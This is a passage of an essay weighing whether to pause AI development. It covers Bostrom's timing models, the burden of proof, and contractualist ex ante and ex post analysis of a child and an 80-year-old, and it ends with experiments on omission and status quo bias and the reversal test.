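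The option to stop AI is worth keeping. Carlsmith recommends "building the brakes", by which he means gaining the ability to restrain AI development if stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. Someone who opposes a pause today could still support this.

Campaigners disagree about how long that option will last. Michael Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, opposes waiting for human-level AI, even though some people hope such systems will help with safety research. One likely difficulty is that companies and governments would have more to lose by stopping once their systems could do most people's jobs. Bostrom, by contrast, fears pausing too early, and both could be right. Governments could reduce both dangers by agreeing on inspections and the conditions for a halt before they order one.

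If Decker is right that AI has no realistic path to killing everyone for at least three years, that is a reason to favour this kind of preparation over an immediate stop. But three years is not long to negotiate and test an international agreement, so even on his estimate there is little reason to delay preparing.

### Whether a pause would ever end

All of these arguments assume that someone would eventually lift the pause. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, thinks AI development is unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time, because people probably won't forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She compares people who worry about this to someone on fire who won't let others put out the flames for fear of never being warm again. She also questions why the present generation should run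 huge risks to prevent later generations from making the decision.

Holly Elmore, who left a job in animal welfare to campaign for an AI pause, recalls in *Holly Elmore's Shortform* hearing from more than one person who feared that AGI would never get built if a pause succeeded. Elmore found this sort of reluctance confusing.

In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) argues that a temporary halt could become a lasting one. Wolajacy attributes AI progress to rising investment and to Moore's law, the long-run tendency of computer chips to improve. Investment depends on momentum, borrowing costs and market sentiment. A pause would break the momentum and frighten investors, so it would probably lead to an "AI winter", a long period of little funding and slow progress, with only Moore's law still driving AI forward.

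That plausibly explains a long delay, but not a permanent one. If the price of computing halved every two and a half years, a training run that costs $10 billion today would cost $1 billion in about eight years and $100 million in about 17. At some point an ordinary company could afford to restart the work without a boom, if the law allowed it.

Bostrom worries that a government might postpone an AI launch each time the date arrived. He compares the decision to getting into cold water. A swimmer fully intends to go in, but the shock is immediate and the pleasure comes later, so at each moment waiting a little longer seems better. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this if there were several developers. He is more worried about a single dominant developer, or an international body with wide discretion over timing.

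He also thinks a moratorium would be easier to lift if officials had adopted it for technical reasons than if a mass movement had won it by making the idea of superintelligence shameful. As a more limited alternative, he suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres were idle.

Some past moratoria were temporary, and others became permanent. Biologists who stopped certain experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 soon resumed them after agreeing on safety precautions. In 2011, after the Fukushima disaster, Germany suspended its oldest nuclear reactors for what was meant to be three months, but they never restarted. An AI pause that required proof that superintelligence is safe, rather than agreement on precautions, might never end.

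Bostrom's simplest model can show how small the chance of permanence would have to be. Let x be the risk of launching now, y the lower risk after a pause, and h the chance that the pause never ends. With 40 years of life if nobody launches and 1,400 after a successful launch, and ignoring deaths during the pause itself, pausing gives people longer expected lives if

h < 1,400 × (x − y) / (1,400 × (1 − y) − 40).

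If a pause would halve a 20% risk, it is worthwhile as long as the chance that it becomes permanent is below about 11%. For halving a 50% risk, the limit is about 35%, and for a 5% risk it is below 3%. These limits depend on the assumption that success would give people 1,400 years of life. If it gave them only 60, the limit for halving a 20% risk would rise to 43%.

Grace calls the stakes of overregulation "minuscule" next to those of regulating too little. That is too strong on Bostrom's assumptions, because a 5% chance of a permanent halt would be enough to outweigh the benefit of a pause that only halved a 5% risk. Her case is much stronger if the danger is closer to Irving's estimate.

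Whether a pause counts as "permanent" also depends on whose interests matter. For future generations, a halt of 60 years would be a brief interruption, and Grace is probably right that people would not abandon such a valuable technology forever. But almost everyone over 40 today would be dead before it ended. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive therefore has to ask whether the pause would end within a few decades. Grace's point that people would want the technology back is weaker evidence that it would end that soon.

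### The burden of proof without a neutral default

If not building AI were neutral, developers would have to justify building it. Opponents of a pause sometimes argue instead that because governments don't halt most new technologies, whoever wants to halt this one should have to make the case. That custom makes sense when mistakes can be corrected, as when a carmaker recalls a model with faulty brakes, but nobody could correct the mistake of building a superintelligence that killed everyone.

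Appealing to caution does not settle the matter either. Critics of the death penalty say that a state should not kill without firm proof that executions save lives. Sunstein and Vermeule suggest the reverse, that uncertainty does not excuse ignoring good evidence that executions would save many people. A patient could argue the same against a government that delayed a promising cure because the danger of AI was uncertain.

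However, a burden of proof can be justified even when the default isn't neutral. An acquittal in a criminal trial isn't neutral, since it may free a murderer, but the prosecution still bears the burden because convicting an innocent person is usually thought worse than acquitting a guilty one. It can also be fair to place the burden on whoever has the evidence and chose to act.

These reasons mostly favor placing the burden of proof on the developers. A fatal launch is the mistake that nobody can correct, and the companies know the most about their own systems and start the process for their own purposes. Carlsmith thinks it reasonable to demand safety cases, or documented arguments that a system is safe, at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. A neutral third party would have to certify that a company had met clear standards before it could legally proceed.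 Bostrom allows that such a rule might be better in theory than an outright ban, but doubts that anyone could specify the criteria precisely enough.

Such a rule would amount to a ban unless it stated what evidence counts and regulators revised it as they learned more.

Governments should have to justify a pause too, because it coerces some people and leaves others to die. The burden should be fairly light at first, when a few months of delay would do little harm and could reveal a great deal, and grow heavier with each extension. A legislature could write this into law by making the pause expire unless members voted to renew it. Supporters of an extension would then have to show what the last period had achieved.

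## Contractualist argument: individual complaints before and after the outcome is known

Contractualism is a moral theory which holds that an act is wrong if any individual affected could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed its best-known version in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On this view, a company that launches superintelligence and a government that delays it must each be able to justify the decision to every person it burdens, however much good it does in total.

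### Comparing complaints one at a time

On Scanlon's view, people can object to a principle only because of what it would do to them. They can't object on behalf of a group, or because the principle lowers total wellbeing. They also can't reasonably reject a principle for burdening them if every alternative would burden someone else much more (Endörfer 2025, *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*). In practice, contractualists look for the strongest individual complaint against each option, then choose the option whose strongest complaint is weakest.

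Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* retells Scanlon's most famous example. A technician, Jones, is getting very painful electric shocks from the equipment that broadcasts the World Cup final. Switching it off would free him, but millions of viewers would miss ten minutes of the match. If we added up the viewers' disappointment, a large enough audience's total would outweigh his pain. Scanlon thinks we must free Jones no matter how many people are watching, because no single viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as his.

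The usual reason for refusing to add complaints together is that nobody suffers the total. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) quotes C. S. Lewis's remark that when two people sitting side by side have toothache, no one in the room feels twice the pain.

The number of people affected still matters in a limited way. Scanlon would save two people from death rather than one, because ignoring the second person would treat their life as if it made no difference. Many contractualists go further and let complaints add up if each is nearly as strong as the complaint on the other side. They might save a large group from paralysis instead of one person from death, but they would never let a person die to prevent any number of headaches.

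### Three vaccines

Scanlon's test is easy to apply when everyone knows what will happen, but most harms begin as risks. The philosopher Johann Frick used a case, which Rüger sets out, to show how this divides contractualists. In this case, a virus will kill one million children unless they all receive one of three vaccines.

One vaccine saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs. A risky vaccine gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, independently of the others. A selective vaccine leaves 999,000 children unharmed but fails for the other 1,000 because of their genes. The doctors know the names of these 1,000 children.

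Contractualists can easily rule out the selective vaccine. Each of the 1,000 children it would kill has a much stronger complaint than any child has about a paralysed leg, so they prefer the paralysing vaccine. The risky vaccine would also kill about 1,000 children, but nobody can tell in advance which ones.

An ex ante complaint depends on a person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Each child's ex ante complaint against the risky vaccine is only 0.1% as strong as a complaint against certain death, and weaker than a complaint about a paralysed leg, so the ex ante view supports the risky vaccine. An ex post complaint depends on what a person actually suffers. If a million children receive the risky vaccine, at least one will almost certainly die. That child's complaint will be stronger than anyone's complaint about a leg, so the ex post view supports the paralysing vaccine.

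Frick defends the ex ante view by considering one child, Ann. Suppose full health is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, and death is worth 0. The paralysing vaccine gives her 8, while the risky one gives her 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 on average. A guardian who cared only about Ann would choose the risky vaccine, and so would the guardian of every other child. Whatever happens, the doctors can tell each family that they did what was best for that child. Rüger rejects the ex ante view but finds this argument "very seductive."

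The same reasoning would justify an early launch of superintelligence if launching gave every person better prospects than waiting. But people of different ages have very different prospects, so a launch differs from Ann's choice in more than the number of people affected.

### Sacrificing someone nobody can identify

Rüger objects that the ex ante view can permit killing one person to spare others a fairly minor harm. In his example, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of extra-heavy glass. The villain makes a bystander choose between shots at the ordinary box, which would kill the hostage inside, and shots at the other 25, whose breaking glass would permanently disfigure the hostages. Disfigurement lowers a life from 10 to 9.5 on the scale used for Ann.

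If the bystander can see that Zeta, one of the hostages, is in the ordinary box, every contractualist would tell the bystander to spare her. If the boxes are opaque and nobody knows where she is, each hostage has a one-in-26 chance of being in the ordinary box. Each hostage's expected value is then 9.62 if the shot is aimed at that box and 9.52 if the others are shot at. The ex ante view therefore tells the bystander to let the villain kill whoever is in the ordinary box. Rüger sees no reason why making the boxes opaque should make this permissible.

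A defender could reply that each hostage would have asked for that choice. But none of them has actually agreed to the gamble, and it appeals to the eventual victim only because nobody yet knows who that will be.

Another worry is that a rule can benefit everyone in prospect but treat a few people terribly. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, discusses a rule that would select a few people at random for painful and dangerous medical experiments. Before the selection, almost everyone can expect to gain from the discoveries. Frick answers that each step of a policy must be justifiable to everyone when it is taken, and that experimenting on an unwilling person who has already been selected fails this test. A government that renewed an AI pause every year would face the same test at each renewal, and by then it might know which patients would die before the next one.

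### Air travel and the people below

The best-known objection to the ex post view is that it seems to forbid air travel. In Endörfer's version, ten million people live under flight paths and never fly. Each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of severe injury from a falling piece of aircraft, so about ten of them will be injured. No passenger would lose as much from a ban on flying as those ten will lose from flights, so flying should be banned on the ex post view. The philosopher Elizabeth Ashford, who devised the original case, pointed out that many other everyday activities would have to stop too.

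*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) describes a case in which the ex post view's verdict oddly depends on how many people a decision covers. A pollutant will make every Californian lose a little finger unless the authorities add a chemical to the water. The chemical has a one-in-40-million chance of killing each person. Across 40 million Californians, someone will probably die, so the ex post view may forbid adding it. In a county of 450,000 people, the chance of a death is only about 1%, so the view may allow it. If every county were that small, each might be allowed to add the chemical even though the state was not, and each resident would face the same risk either way.

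Endörfer defends the ex post view by appealing to compensation. An Amish farmer called Jeb, who never flies, loses an arm to falling debris. If $500,000 would fully make up for the injury and Jeb is guaranteed to receive it, he no longer has the strongest complaint, and the flights can continue.

The ex ante view has trouble explaining why Jeb should get this money. For each person under the flight paths, 50 cents in advance has the same expected value as a one-in-a-million chance of $500,000, so on this view nobody has a reason to reject the advance payment. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell Jeb after the accident that his 50 cents had already compensated him. He considers the reply that people would still have a duty to help Jeb. If that duty requires restoring his losses, the ex post view would permit flights too, but if it covers only emergency care, Jeb remains much worse off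 than he needed to be.

Compensation can't repair a death, so Endörfer accepts that the ex post view is demanding when an activity kills people. He suggests that perhaps planes shouldn't fly over homes if someone is bound to be killed. He makes an exception for activities that save more people than they kill, such as letting ambulances break traffic rules. Building superintelligence might qualify if it succeeded, but an AI catastrophe would kill the people superintelligence was supposed to save.

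### Positions between the two views

Suikkanen keeps the ex post view's concern with what people actually suffer, but also counts their complaints about the risks they were exposed to. If a man plays Russian roulette with someone else's head, the victim can object to having been put in danger even if the gun doesn't fire. If it does fire, the victim also has a complaint about being killed. Everyone could therefore still object, after a successful launch, to the risk the company took with their lives.

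For the vaccines, Suikkanen combines each child's complaints. A child with a paralysed leg has suffered the injury and also lived under a rule that made it certain. A child killed by the risky vaccine has suffered a much worse harm but lived under a much smaller risk. If the complaint about risk carries enough weight, the paralysed child's total is larger and the theory favours the risky vaccine. Suikkanen says the weights can be set to match whatever the right principles turn out to be. That protects the theory from counterexamples, but it also makes the theory of little help to someone who doesn't already know how to weigh an AI risk against a delayed cure.

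Steuwer takes an ex ante view but distinguishes people who are unlucky from people who are doomed. Suppose a measure will kill exactly one of 40 million Californians. If it will kill the one person who carries a particular gene, that person is already certain to die and has a full complaint, even if nobody knows who they are. If a truly random process will pick the victim, everyone has a tiny chance of dying and only a tiny complaint.

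He supports the distinction with a wartime story that its source could not vouch for. Pilots at an Allied base had a one-in-four chance of surviving their missions. A proposed alternative would have doubled the number of survivors by sending half of the pilots on one-way flights and letting the other half live. The base rejected it, apparently because it doomed particular pilots.

Steuwer argues that a coin toss can count as random at the level of human choice even if physics determines how it lands, because nobody can choose to toss it with exactly the force that produces heads. This answers the objection that nothing may be truly random.

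Applied to AI, this view strengthens some complaints against a pause. A woman whose untreatable tumour will kill her within two years is doomed by a ten-year pause if an immediate launch would have saved her. A launch is harder to classify, because the way a finished system was trained may already determine whether it will kill everyone. If so, either everyone is doomed or no one is. Steuwer's Californian case offers little guidance here, because the people in it know that someone is doomed, whereas people facing a launch don't know whether anyone is.

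### A child of 10 and a person of 80

A hypothetical example can show how far these views differ about a pause. In it, launching superintelligence now kills everyone with probability p, and waiting ten years cuts that risk to 5%. Success adds 20 years to each person's life, far less than in Bostrom's model. A 10-year-old would live another 70 years without superintelligence and is certain to survive the wait.

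A person of 80 has a 40% chance of outliving it. Those who don't will live another 5 years on average, and those who do will then have 4 years left. Without superintelligence, a person of 80 therefore has on average

0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (10 + 4) = 8.6 years.

Suppose p is 10%. Launching now gives them these expected years:

- Child: 0.9 × (70 + 20) = 81
- Person of 80: 0.9 × (8.6 + 20) = 25.7

Waiting gives the child ten safe years and then a 95% chance of 80 more. The person of 80 has to survive the wait before facing the launch:

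- Child: 10 + 0.95 × (60 + 20) = 86
- Person of 80: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × [10 + 0.95 × (4 + 20)] = 16.1

The child's complaint against launching is 5 years, and the older person's complaint against pausing is about 10 years. The complaint against pausing is larger, so the ex ante view favours launching.

The result depends on p. In years, the child's complaint against launching is 90p − 4, and the older person's complaint against waiting is 12.5 − 28.6p. They are equal when p is about 14%. Above that, the child has the larger complaint, so the ex ante view favours waiting.

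The threshold also depends on how much people gain from success. It would be about 7% if success added only five years of life, and about 33% if success gave everyone the 1,400 years in Bostrom's model.

Neither policy is in everyone's interest across most of this range. The child does better by waiting whenever waiting reduces the risk at all, because the extra 20 years will still be available in a decade. The older person does better from an immediate launch until p reaches about 44%. Between 5% and 44%, nobody can tell both of them that the same policy is in their interest, as Frick's doctors could tell every family.

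A child's complaint is half as strong as that of a person of 80, so if complaints added up, two children would be enough to outweigh one person of 80, and children far outnumber people of that age. On the strict view, these numbers don't matter. They would be harder to dismiss for a contractualist who lets similar complaints add up. In another case, Steuwer treats a complaint about a 50% chance of death as close enough to a complaint about certain death for the two to be weighed together. By that standard, the number of children would count and would probably favour waiting.

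Rüger's worry about ignorance applies here too. Suppose a medical test could tell 80-year-olds whether they would outlive the wait. Someone who learned she would die during the wait could expect 22.5 years from launching and 5 from waiting, so her complaint against the pause would rise to 17.5 years. Someone who learned he would outlive it could expect 30.6 years from launching and 32.8 from waiting, so he would instead have a complaint of 2.2 years against launching. The test would nearly double the largest ex ante complaint without changing either policy.

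Endangering people may also need a stronger justification than blocking help for them. The child's complaint is entirely about being endangered. The child loses 9 expected years to that danger if the launch happens now and 4 if it happens later, a difference of 5 years. If complaints about being endangered count double, those 5 years become 10 and the two sides are nearly even. If they count triple, the case for waiting is clearly stronger.

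The launch endangers the older person too, but he would rather take that risk than wait. If the extra danger to him also counted double despite his wishes, his complaint against the pause would shrink to about 7 years, making it smaller than the child's.

### The same choice after the outcome is known

On the simplest ex post view, only the worst loss anyone suffers matters. A child killed by an immediate launch loses 90 years of life, while the same child killed by a launch ten years later loses 80, so this view favours waiting. Absurdly, it would still favour waiting if the immediate launch had a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone and the later one had a 5% chance.

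A better ex post view discounts each loss by the chance that someone will suffer it. Under this rule, the complaint against launching is 10% of 90 years, or 9 years. Steuwer formulates the rule but rejects the ex post view. Endörfer also allows for discounting when harm is far from certain.

The complaint against waiting is larger. A later catastrophe contributes only 4 years (5% of 80). But among the millions of people aged 80, some are practically certain to die during the wait. Such a person lives about 5 more years, whereas a successful launch would have given the average 80-year-old another 28.6. The loss is about 24 years, with no discount for probability.

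The figure of 24 years is somewhat generous to opponents of the pause. Rüger points out in a footnote that a complaint depends on what the person would have had under the alternative, and launching carries a risk too. Compared with the 25.7 years that a person of 80 can expect from launching, the loss is about 21 years. For someone who would have had only 5 years left without superintelligence, the loss is 17.5 years. All three figures are well above 9. With the figure of 24, the complaint against launching is larger only if p exceeds 26%.

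The table gives the largest complaint against each option when p is 10%, in years of life.

| View | Against launching | Against waiting | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | 5 | 10 | Launching |
| Ex ante, danger counted double | 10 | 10 | Neither |
| Ex post, ignoring probability | 90 | 80 | Waiting |
| Ex post, discounted | 9 | 24 | Launching |

A real pause could have victims who lose more than a person of 80 would. Some children will have cancers that kill them within ten years. If an immediate launch would have cured one of them, that child loses almost as much as a child killed by AI, and such children almost certainly exist. The discounted ex post view would then count very heavily against a pause, though less heavily the more uncertain the cures are.

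But years of life may not be the right measure of a complaint. Some philosophers give extra weight to the complaints of people who are worse off. A child who dies at 10 has had far less life than someone who dies at 85, so this extra weight could also double the strength of the child's complaint, without relying on the distinction between endangering people and failing to help them.

### Compensating and consulting people

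Governments could reduce the older person's complaint by funding medical research during the pause. If that research raised the life expectancy of 80-year-olds by nearly five years, the ex ante complaints would be equal when p is 10%. The research would be "compensation" in Endörfer's broad sense, which covers benefits owed to people who bear a risk even if nobody has wronged them. It would do less to reduce complaints ex post, because some patients would still die early in the pause and get nothing from it.

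Contractualism also allows complaints that have nothing to do with years of life. Endörfer imagines a rule that lets people point a gun at a stranger's legs and pull the trigger with five of its six chambers loaded, provided they pay for any injury. Anyone could reject that rule because of how it lets people treat one another, even if the money fully compensated for the harm. He quotes the philosopher Peter Railton's warning against treating compensation as "a fee that frees one from the obligation of consulting others."

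On this reasoning, people could reject a principle that lets companies endanger everyone without consulting them, even if the total benefits of launching outweighed the harms. People aged 80 could likewise reject a principle that lets officials prolong a pause without consulting those who will die during it.

### When everyone loses together

The discounted ex post view favours launching mainly because an AI catastrophe would kill everybody or nobody, while deaths during a pause happen one at a time and some are certain. Suppose instead that launching now gave each person an independent 10% chance of dying, and launching later gave each survivor an independent 5% chance. The child and the person of 80 would have the same prospects as before, so their ex ante complaints would not change.

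The ex post result would reverse if each of the eight billion people faced a separate risk. Some child would then certainly lose 90 years under an immediate launch, and some child would certainly lose 80 under a later one, so the complaint against launching would rise from 9 to 90 and the complaint against waiting from 24 to 80. The ex post view would therefore forbid a launch that was sure to kill about 800 million people but allow one with a 10% chance of killing everyone, although the expected number of deaths is the same.

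Steuwer uses a similar case against the ex post view. In it, a gas has a one-in-40-million chance of killing all 40 million Californians. On average it kills one person, as does a measure that is certain to kill one random Californian. If ex post contractualists discount the complaints about the gas, each one is trivial, and they have to permit the gas. To treat the gas as seriously as the certain death, they would have to add up millions of tiny complaints, which they refused to do for the football viewers.

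Most people would consider extinction worse than the death of a tenth of humanity, so a theory that makes a risk easier to justify because it would leave no survivors is surely incomplete. There is still some reason to treat a shared risk more leniently, since nobody benefits from anyone else's death.

Part of the answer may be that the example counts only each person's own years. A grandmother killed in a catastrophe also loses her hope that her grandchildren will outlive her, but only if they die too. Scanlon's test can include this loss because it gives her a personal reason to object. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, argues instead that the most popular ex ante and ex post views are wrong and that people should sometimes prevent a small risk of serious harm to a large number of people.

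### Whether contractualism gives extinction less priority

Shared risks are also central to an argument that contractualists should worry less about existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. *Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran 2025) describes a philanthropist, Arthur, who can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI safety research for a country of 100 million people. The country faces a one-in-a-million risk of an AI catastrophe that would kill everyone in it, and the research would halve that risk, saving 50 lives on average.

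Ex ante, each citizen gains only a one-in-two-million better chance of survival, so each has a far weaker claim than a dying patient. The ex post view would favour the research if the citizens' risks were separate, because the research would then save about 50 people. But the catastrophe will kill either 100 million people or nobody, so there is no outcome in which the research saves about 50, and Arthur can be almost certain that it will save no one. Curran concludes that contractualists of both kinds must treat the patients.

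Letting similar claims add up doesn't help the citizens much. Curran says that a claim counts against a stronger one only if its holder could permissibly refuse to give it up to save the person with the stronger claim. Someone who sees a child choking across the road has to help, even at a tiny risk of being hit by a car. Claims about tiny risks therefore don't count against the stronger claim, however many people have them.

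Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reaches a similar conclusion from the ex ante view. It compares work on existential risk with donations to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. The nets greatly improve some poor people's chances of survival, while a small reduction in extinction risk does very little for any one person. Future generations don't change the result, because each possible future person has only a tiny chance of existing and so only a tiny claim. That removes one of the most common arguments for a long pause, that extinction would prevent countless future lives.

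Curran acknowledges in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* that this reasoning may discredit contractualism instead. Suppose a volcano has a 0.05% chance of killing all ten million people in a city. Engineers could remove the danger, saving 5,000 lives on average, but the money would otherwise save one patient, Donald. The argument seems to require saving Donald, although most people would expect a government to protect the city.

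Curran suggests that governments can justify a disaster prevention programme as a whole because, over many years and places, it will almost certainly save someone. But the same reasoning could justify including projects that save nobody. It also works poorly for extinction, because there is no long series of extinctions over which a programme could expect to save people.

None of this shows that contractualists should oppose an AI pause. The argument depends on tiny reductions in risk, but the pause in the example lowers everyone's risk by five percentage points, 100,000 times as much as Arthur's donation. The pause also passes Curran's test, because few people think anyone must accept a one-in-20 chance of death to save a stranger. The children's claims would therefore count and could add up. And Curran's argument is about whom to help, whereas a company that launches superintelligence is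 deciding whether to endanger people.

The argument applies to small contributions. If one company's restraint lowered the risk by only a hundredth of a percentage point, a child would gain about three days of expected life. The child's claim to that gain would be weak, but if rival companies carried on, the restraint would probably delay the cures very little too.

Frick accepts that contractualism cannot be the whole of morality. He imagines that a mining company can either rescue one trapped miner or spend the money on safety measures that would cut every other miner's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. The trapped miner has the strongest ex ante claim however many other miners there are. With 100 others, Frick would rescue him, even though two more of them would be expected to die. With a million, 20,000 more would be expected to die, and he thinks a loss that large should override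 the trapped miner's claim. Rüger objects that a theory loses much of its value if its supporters abandon it whenever it gives the wrong answer.

Counting deaths would not clearly favour the pause in the example either, because the pause would save about 400 million lives on average and might cost up to 620 million. But most of the people who died waiting would be old and would lose far fewer years of life than a child killed in a catastrophe.

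## Experiments: how people judge inaction and the status quo

Much of the moral case against AI developers depends on intuitions about examples, such as the intuition that a driver must not run over one man to save five others. Psychologists have tested intuitions like these, and some have concluded that people judge inaction too leniently. If so, the belief that imposing AI risk is worse than imposing a pause could be just a bias.

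Besides this omission bias, people may have status quo bias, which means preferring the present state of affairs just because it is the present one.

### The flu vaccine

In *Reference points and omission bias*, Baron and Ritov (1994) describe an experiment they published in 1990. Participants imagined that their child had a 10-in-10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would kill some children. Participants then gave the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate their child.

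A parent who cared only about the child's survival would accept any vaccine death rate below 10 in 10,000. Most participants set their limit well below nine. The reluctant participants would tolerate about five on average, as if a death from the vaccine were twice as bad as a death from flu. Some would accept no vaccine risk at all.

If a pause would spare a woman a five-point risk of an AI catastrophe but deprive her of a ten-point chance of a cure, a factor of two would matter. The average reluctant parent, choosing for her as they would for a child, would be on the borderline between pause and launch, but would choose the launch if the chance of a cure were 50 points. But AI companies don't have the authority to choose for the public, as parents do for their children.

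Baron and Ritov also report that the reluctance fell sharply when participants learned that the children killed by the vaccine would have died of flu anyway. *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990), Ritov and Baron's original paper, also reports that participants were more reluctant if the vaccine's deaths would fall on a particular risk group, even though the overall probability was the same and no test could show which children belonged to the group.

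### Replications of omission bias

In other experiments, participants make a moral judgment instead of a decision. In a 1991 study by Spranca, Minsk and Baron, a tennis player, John, knows that his opponent is allergic to cayenne pepper. In one ending, John recommends a salad dressing that contains it. In the other, the opponent orders the dressing before John can recommend it, and John says nothing. Ten of the 33 participants thought John behaved worse when he recommended the dressing, and the other 23 saw no difference.

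Jamison and colleagues repeated an experiment from the 1991 study with 313 people in 2020. FORRT's database entry, *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, lists the replication as successful. Participants rated harm through action as more immoral than harm through inaction and assigned more responsibility for it, with effects of at least 0.45 standard deviations.

The broadest estimate comes from *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), a meta-analysis of 49 effects from 21 samples. The average difference between actions and omissions was 0.45 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, someone judging a harmful action would rate it worse than someone else judging the matching omission about 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The confidence interval was wide, from 0.14 to 0.77, and there was some sign that journals had favoured positive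 results. The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions, so people may condemn a harmful act without being equally reluctant to choose it.

Some evidence comes from real decisions. Asch, Baron and colleagues, in *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, sent 200 questionnaires to subscribers of a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. According to Baron and Ritov, mothers who showed omission bias were more likely to resist the vaccine. The readers of such a magazine are hardly typical parents, and a correlation can't show that the bias caused the resistance. Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, challenge the whole interpretation, asking in their subtitle where the "omission" and the "bias" are.

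### Replications of status quo bias

*Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) reports the classic experiments on the status quo. In one of them, participants divided a government budget between car safety and highway safety. Some chose among four possible divisions with none marked as current, while others chose among the same four with one described as the current budget. If people cared only about the merits of each division, that label should have made no difference.

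Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of these questions with two groups of just over 300 Americans. They calculated that the original study had, on average, only a 57% chance of detecting effects of the size it reported, which gave them reason to check its results. They measured the results with Cohen's h, a comparison of two proportions in which 0.5 counts as a medium difference.

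| Choice | Effect of being the status quo (Cohen's h) |
|---|---|
| Safety budget | At least 0.44 for every option |
| Job at a college | 0.27 to 0.75 |
| Investment portfolio | 0.16 to 0.47 |
| Colour of a new car | No consistent effect |

Xiao and colleagues suggest that the failure with car colours occurred because changing the colour costs almost nothing and involves little uncertainty, whereas a new job could mean moving house and might turn out badly. If they are right, part of what looks like status quo bias is sensible caution.

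*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) cites a survey of Californian electricity customers that is harder to explain. One group had much more reliable electricity than the other. When the researchers offered both groups six combinations of price and reliability, about 60% of each group preferred the one they already had, and fewer than 6% preferred the other group's. Some customers may have settled where the service suited them, but that can hardly account for such a large difference.

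A common explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to give more weight to a loss than to a gain of the same size. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease threatened to kill 600 people. When the options were stated as lives saved, 72% of participants chose to save 200 people for certain over a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same options were stated as deaths, 78% chose the gamble.

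Descriptions of AI policy could have the same effect. Bostrom's surgery analogy treats deaths from disease as losses that a launch might prevent, which may make gambling more attractive than it is in Häggström's taxi story, where the passengers begin safe and stand to lose everything. Every description of the choice has some starting point, so a strong reaction to either story is weak evidence about which imposition is worse.

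### How the two biases apply to AI

In most of these experiments, doing nothing also preserves the status quo. But if voters and legislators do nothing about AI, companies will go on developing technology that changes the world. Keeping the world's present technology would require governments to stop them.

In 1992, Ritov and Baron tested cases where keeping the status quo required action and doing nothing would end it. Participants preferred to let it end. Later experiments found some attachment to the status quo that was independent of inaction, but omission bias explained much of the original status quo effect.

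So a legislator's own omission bias would favour leaving AI companies alone, and anticipated regret could strengthen that bias. In Baron and Ritov's first 1994 experiment, 62 students compared two investors who had earned the same amount and missed the same larger profit. One had switched investments and the other had decided not to. About two-thirds of the students thought the one who hadn't switched would feel better. A politician might expect to feel worse about patients who died because of a pause than about people killed by an AI system that nobody had stopped.

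The same legislator might also blame developers more than governments for a catastrophe, because the developers acted. Omission bias can therefore make either AI risk or a pause seem more objectionable, depending on whose conduct people are judging. It can't be the main reason campaigners want a pause, since they are asking governments to take drastic action.

### The reversal test

Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord devised a test for status quo bias in arguments about consequences. Their example was a safe treatment that would make everyone more intelligent. Many people expected bad results from it, such as boredom or better weapons. Bostrom and Ord asked whether those people would therefore prefer everyone to be slightly less intelligent. Anyone who says no must think the present level is better than a little more or a little less.

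Most possible values of a quantity are not the best one, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the present value were. A change in one direction or the other would usually be an improvement. People who oppose both an increase and a decrease therefore have to explain why the present value is special. If they can't, Bostrom and Ord think there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

Now consider a senator who opposes both faster and slower AI development. The senator has to explain why the present pace is best, although it results from things like investors' confidence and the supply of chips. Bostrom and Ord discuss four kinds of explanation:

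- *Evolution* may have brought a quantity to its best value, as with the size of the human heart. Competition between AI companies might do something similar, but it rewards profit, and the most profitable pace need not be the safest or the one that saves most lives.
- *Transition costs* can make a change not worth the trouble. Slowing down could ruin investors and speeding up could overwhelm regulators. These costs are a better argument against a short pause, whose benefits may also be short-lived, than against a permanent improvement.
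- *Risk* favours staying put only if the expected losses from moving exceed the expected gains. Someone who fears extinction from fast development has a reason to slow down, which is different from a reason to keep the present pace.
- *Person-affecting ethics*, the stance of Bostrom's timing models, could favour a compromise between the old, who want speed, and the young, who can wait. It would still be a coincidence if that compromise were the present pace.

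The senator does have a good reply, which is that the present pace is probably wrong but governments would do more harm than good by trying to change it. This is an argument from transition costs, and it doesn't assume that investors have found the ideal speed by chance. The senator would then have to defend that view of governments.

People who want AI development to go slower and people who want it to go faster both pass this version of the test. But either group can have trouble when the test is applied to a different quantity. Most supporters of a pause would stop AI at roughly its present level of ability without withdrawing the models people already use. They have to explain why that level is better than a slightly lower one. They can answer that existing models have a record of use and that stronger ones could cause an irreversible disaster, so the risks on the two sides are very unequal.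 That seems a good answer, although it would also have justified stopping at an earlier level.

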